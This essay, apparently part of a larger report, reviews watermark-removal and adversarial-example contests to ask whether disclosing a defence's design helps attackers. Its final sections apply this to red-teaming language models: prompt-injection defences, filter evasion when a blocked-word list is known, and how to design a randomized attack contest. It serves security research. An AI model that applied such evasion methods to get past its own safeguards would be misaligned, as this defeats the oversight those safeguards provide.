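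quality = 10 log₁₀(255² / *m*)

where *m* is the average squared change in a pixel's brightness, which runs from 0 to 255. Each extra 10 dB means that the squared change is ten times smaller.

The organisers, Mauro Barni and Alessandro Piva, reported the results in ECRYPT's *Proceedings of the 2nd WAVILA Challenge (2nd WaCha)* (2007):

| | Design secret | Design public |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses that sent uploads | Over 300 | Over 100 |
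| Uploads | 72,074 | 721,734 |
| Uploads that erased a watermark at 30 dB or better | 13.9% | 2.9% |
| Participants who erased all three | 10 | 17 |
| Best average quality | 39.22 dB | 58.07 dB |

After the disclosure, the best quality rose by almost 19 dB, which means the squared change to the images was about 77 times smaller. But the whole improvement came from one researcher, Andreas Westfeld, who described his attacks in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (2006). The next-best second-phase attacker reached 36.76 dB, less than the first-phase winners had achieved without knowing the design. Everyone else who succeeded barely exceeded the minimum quality, and most of them were from a single French institute.

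The share of successful uploads fell after disclosure because Westfeld's method needed an enormous number of small trial changes, most of which left the watermark in place. An organiser who compared the two phases by success rate per attempt would have got the mistaken impression that disclosure made attackers worse, and would have missed the best attack of the contest.

The quality scale is also a poor guide to what people see. Westfeld found that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, which is hard to notice, lowers its score to about 20 dB. The first-phase winners' pictures had a few obvious blotches but scored 38 dB or more.

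### How attackers learned the secret

The first-phase winners came from Binghamton University. In *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) explain that they set out to identify the design before attacking it. They knew that designers usually hide watermarks in one of a few standard mathematical descriptions of a picture. For each description they suspected, they damaged a test picture so severely that the detector should find the watermark only if their guess was right.

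One of these pictures scored below 4 dB, yet the detector still found the watermark. The team concluded from this that the design worked on blocks of eight by eight pixels. Similar tests narrowed the watermark's location to 12 of the 64 components that describe each block. The team also found that a few large changes could disrupt the detector. In one photograph, they erased the watermark by altering four of 49,152 numbers.

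Craver and colleagues use the term super-robustness for this kind of weakness, in which a watermark survives extreme damage and so reveals how it works. They identified the design with only dozens of queries, which they attribute partly to their knowledge of common watermarking methods. Attackers in the SaTML contest similarly benefited from assuming that other teams' defences would resemble their own.

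Westfeld found the same 12 components by experiment, and the organisers' announcement confirmed them. A third team learned which algorithm the organisers had used by getting the information out of people, which *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) calls social engineering. That team still didn't win the contest. Its best results, between 34 and 38 dB, were lower on every photograph than those of the Binghamton team, which had worked out the design itself.

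By the end of the first phase, at least three teams knew much of what the organisers were about to publish, so that phase is a poor stand-in for a test in which attackers know nothing.

### What else changed between the phases

Westfeld won the second phase with a sensitivity attack. *Design and analysis of the first BOWS Contest* (Piva and Barni, 2007) describes this type of attack as the most successful in the contest. The attacker starts with a picture in which the detector can only just find the watermark, makes small changes and notes which ones erase it. The attacker can then combine the most effective changes to erase the watermark with very little damage to the picture. The method needs only yes-or-no answers, like the attacks that Brendel and colleagues later made on image classifiers.

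It also needs many queries. Westfeld used about 100,000 for each photograph, or 300,000 in all. When BOWS began, the organisers limited each internet address to 30 uploads a day by their own account, or 40 by Westfeld's. Even at 40 a day, one address would have needed more than 20 years to make that many queries. In January the organisers raised the limit to 5,000 a day, which cut the time to 60 days, roughly what remained of the first phase. Nobody erased all three watermarks in the first six weeks.

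The query limit therefore probably protected the watermark more than secrecy did. Westfeld began the sensitivity attack just over a week after the first phase ended, but concluded that the same quality would have been possible without knowing the algorithm. Disclosure helped by ruling out approaches that would have failed.

Two other changes make the phases hard to compare. Attackers in the second phase had an extra three months, and some had been practising since December, which should have improved their results. But the second phase had no prize and far fewer participants, which should have made the results worse. Nobody can separate these effects from the effect of disclosure using the published figures.

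Better evidence comes from Comesaña and Pérez-González, whose sensitivity attack treats any detector as a black box and so made no use of the design. It reached between 56.3 and 58.2 dB on the three photographs, and its average was within about 1 dB of Westfeld's. A small part of the full attack was enough to pass 40 dB on every photograph, which would have won the first phase.

However, the attackers ran the attack on their own computers, which only the disclosure made possible. Once they had the algorithm, they searched for its secret key by trying every possibility in turn, and found it after nine days and fewer than 180,000 combinations of key and message length. With the key, they could build their own copy of the detector and query it as often as they liked. According to the organisers, such an attack could have taken weeks for a single photograph through the contest's website.

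Disclosure can therefore help attackers even if they never use what they learn about the design, because it lets them practise in private. Disclosing a model's name has the same effect when anyone can download the model or buy access to it.

The search for the key also exposed a flaw that the first phase could not have revealed. Someone with the key can add a false watermark to another picture as well as erase a real one. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, publishing the algorithm should do no harm as long as the key stays secret, but this key was short enough to guess. Barni and Piva concluded that knowing the algorithm mainly saves time for people erasing a watermark, but is necessary for attacking the key.

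### Two tracks at the same time

A contest can avoid the problem of extra practice by testing informed and uninformed attackers at the same time. Erasing the Invisible (2024), a watermark contest at the NeurIPS conference, ran two tracks from 16 September to 7 November. In the black-box track, entrants received only 300 watermarked pictures. In the beige-box track, they received another 300 with details of the watermarking methods, though not the exact settings. They could submit results to each track up to five times a day and see their scores.

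Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, give the scores of the top three teams in each track. Lower numbers are better for the attacker:

| Track | Team | Pictures with a watermark still detectable | Loss of quality | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods secret | MBZUAI | 4.3% | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Methods secret | SHARIF | 6.3% | 0.158 | 0.170 |
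| Methods secret | UFL | 8.7% | 0.177 | 0.197 |
| Methods disclosed | MBZUAI | 3.7% | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| Methods disclosed | SONY | 5.0% | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Methods disclosed | SHARIF | 12.7% | 0.222 | 0.256 |

The total is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two scores, with the percentage written as a fraction. The same team won both tracks. It failed to erase the watermark from 13 pictures when the methods were secret and from 11 when it knew them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its total score was slightly worse in the disclosed track because it damaged the pictures more. The SHARIF team failed on 19 pictures when the methods were secret and on 38 when it knew them.

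Knowing the methods can't have made the task harder, since a team could always ignore the information. The disclosed track must therefore have been harder in some other way, or the teams must have put less work into it. The two tracks used different pictures and apparently a different mixture of watermarks. If the disclosed watermarks were harder to remove, that could have hidden a benefit of knowing the methods.

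The winners also used what they had learned in the disclosed track to attack the secret one. They inspected all 300 pictures in the secret track for traces of a watermark, either in the picture itself or in a plot of its frequencies, and sorted them into four groups by what they saw. About two-thirds had visible traces, and for those Shamshad and colleagues reused or adapted the methods they had developed for the two disclosed watermarks. To compare the tracks without this carryover, an organiser would have to admit each team to only one.

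The remaining third of the pictures had no visible traces, so the winners had to alter them more heavily and lost some fine detail. Secrecy therefore seems to have hindered the winners in this contest only where the watermark left no clue to its design.

Overall, the watermarks were not much safer in the secret track. Ding, An and colleagues report in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that the five best teams in both tracks erased the watermarks from at least 89% of the pictures on average. In all, 298 teams made 2,722 submissions.

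### The music industry's challenge

Scott Craver of the winning BOWS team had attacked secret watermarks before. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six anti-piracy technologies, four of which were watermarks for recorded music. Entrants had three weeks, and SDMI told them nothing about how the watermarks worked.

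For each watermark, entrants received one song with and without the watermark, and a second song that contained it. They had to remove the watermark from the second song without spoiling the sound. An online checker told them whether they had succeeded. Craver, McGregor and colleagues point out in *Reading Between the Lines* that SDMI gave them less information than a real copyright infringer would have. Their attacks still passed the online checker for all four watermarks.

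The team broke the first of these without understanding much about it, by measuring the difference between the two versions of one song and reversing the same change in the other song. It later worked out that the watermark consisted of faint echoes, which gave it terms to search for in patent records. There it found a patent that appeared to describe the same scheme. The patent told the team little it didn't already know, but anyone could have read about the supposedly secret design there.

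Some of the team's successes are disputed because the music also had to sound right. SDMI's expert listeners approved the team's results for one watermark, but people still disagreed about those for others. The team thought it could have reduced the damage to the sound with more protected music to study.

SDMI's rules also excluded an attack that the finished product would have had to resist. The watermarks seemed meant to detect compressed songs, probably by including a fragile signal that compression would damage. A pirate could have repaired the fragile signal and left the rest alone, but the challenge rewarded only people who removed the watermark.

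For the other two technologies, secrecy and poor organisation prevented a proper test. One added a code to each compact disc. The checker rejected even SDMI's own correct examples, and SDMI never repaired it. From the samples, the team concluded that the code probably had no more than 16 bits, so someone with a real device could have tried all 65,536 possibilities. For the other technology, SDMI supplied no music, and the team decided not to analyse it. An organiser could have counted both as surviving the challenge, even though entrants had little chance to examine either.

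SDMI held no second round with full information, so we can't tell from its challenge how much disclosure would have helped. But we can roughly compare the team's results across the six technologies. The team had no documentation for the four watermarks and still succeeded, because it had examples and a working checker. It got stuck on the technologies where it lacked one or the other.

### The defence that won in 2017

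In the cases so far, attackers could learn about the target by testing it, but attackers in a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) could not. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, in which some teams submitted programs that alter pictures to fool image classifiers, and others submitted classifiers built to resist them. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret pictures and then ran every defence on the results.

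*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes a program by Liao and colleagues that tries to remove an attacker's changes from a picture before a classifier labels it. They report that it came first among 107 teams in the defence track, where defences faced 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a particular one. The best defences in the contest labelled more than 90% of the altered pictures correctly.

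The attackers had tried to prepare for unknown targets. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the method that won both attack tracks. To cause any wrong label, the winners altered each picture to fool eight known classifiers at once, hoping it would also fool others. But the defenders could prepare for this more easily than the attackers could prepare for the defence. Liao and colleagues had trained their program on 14 kinds of attack, most of them tuned against several classifiers at once.

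After Liao and colleagues released their code and trained models, Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the defence with white-box access. Using a standard gradient attack without adapting it, they reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to zero and could make it give any label they chose. They changed each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, while the contest had allowed up to 16. Athalye and colleagues also reduced accuracy to zero when they attacked another defence that did well in the contest, the one that resized and padded pictures at random.

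This is by far the largest gap between a secret test and an open one. Part of the disagreement concerns what "white-box" means. Liao and colleagues used the term for tests in which the attacker could inspect the classifier but didn't know that a defence would clean up the picture first. Athalye and Carlini considered such a test nearly worthless, because any serious attacker would suspect a defence and look for a way around it. They thought that even a black-box attacker should know which defence is in place and lack only its exact settings.

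Kurakin and colleagues took a more favourable view of secret tests. They agreed that cleaning up pictures fails against attackers who know about the defence and have full access, but they took the contest as evidence that it can work in practice against attackers without that knowledge and access. Both views are consistent with the results. A company that keeps its classifier out of attackers' reach might benefit from the defence for a while, but it would have to expect the defence to fail if the model leaked.

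A follow-up contest gave attackers something between secrecy and full access. According to *CAAD 2018* (Alzantot, 2018), the rules were almost the same as before, but the 2017 entrants had been required to publish their code, so newcomers could study the earlier attacks and defences. Alzantot's team won both attack tracks and came third in defence. Because everyone could use the published code, we can't tell from the contest how disclosure affects attackers alone. Anderson's argument that openness can help both sides equally applies here too.

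### Why the results conflict

In BOWS, an attack that ignored the design did almost as well as the best attack by someone who knew it. At NIPS, the defence that came first when designs were secret failed completely once attackers knew its design. The results most likely differ because only the BOWS attackers got feedback. They could test thousands of changes a day and learn from the results, so keeping the design secret did little more than delay them. The NIPS attackers got no responses from the defences, so they had no way to make up for what they didn't know.

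The evidence on language models fits this explanation. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with a search program that received the results of its attempts, and disclosing the details of the defence helped the program much less than disclosure helped attackers at NIPS. Attackers in the SaTML contest could also practise freely, and they broke every hidden defence.

Access to the weights is another possible reason. Athalye and Carlini knew how the NIPS defence worked, but they also had the trained program and could use its gradients. Someone who had read only a description would have had to build a substitute, and might have done much worse. The drop to zero therefore shows what attackers can do with full access, and probably exaggerates the value of a description alone. The BOWS result is the better guide to what attackers would gain in a test of Larch, the imaginary bank's assistant, from reading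 about its filter, because they could already send Larch messages.

Disclosure may also help attackers more against some targets than others. The preface to ECRYPT's proceedings suggests that knowing a watermarking algorithm helps little when the boundary between pictures with and without a detectable watermark is very complicated, because attackers still have to use trial and error. If the boundary were simple, they could calculate the best change directly. The boundary between requests that a language model refuses and those it answers is presumably complicated. But a filter that blocks a fixed list of words follows a simple rule, and attackers who know the list can avoid those words immediately.

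All these comparisons also depend on a few exceptional people. Without Westfeld, the best score in BOWS would have been lower after disclosure than before. Organisers who care about the worst case have good reason to look at the best attack, but one skilled and patient person can make either condition look more dangerous.

### What a direct test would require

In each of these cases, the organisers withheld designs, trained models or both, so the results are more relevant to whether evaluators should explain a target's defences than to whether they should name it. The organisers also did not assign attackers to the secret and open conditions at random. People chose whether to stay for the second phase of BOWS, and teams could enter both tracks of Erasing the Invisible.

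To measure the effect of a name, an organiser could let every attacker query the same version of a language model and decide by lot who sees its real name and who sees a code name. Everything else would have to match, including the number of tries, the prizes and the judge. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attackers who succeed in each group, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

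*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If disclosing the model's name raised the share from 50% to 65%, the organiser would need about 170 attackers in each group, which a public contest could recruit. If it raised the share only to 55%, each group would need about 1,560 attackers. The total of about 3,120 is more than the almost 2,000 people who took part in the 2025 Arena contest.

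The organiser could use fewer people by giving each attacker several models, some named and some not, and comparing each person's results across the two conditions. Attackers differ enormously in skill, and this would prevent a few experts in the same group from deciding the outcome. But participants would have to keep what they learned to themselves. If someone who knew a model's name described its habits to the others, they could recognise it despite its code name.
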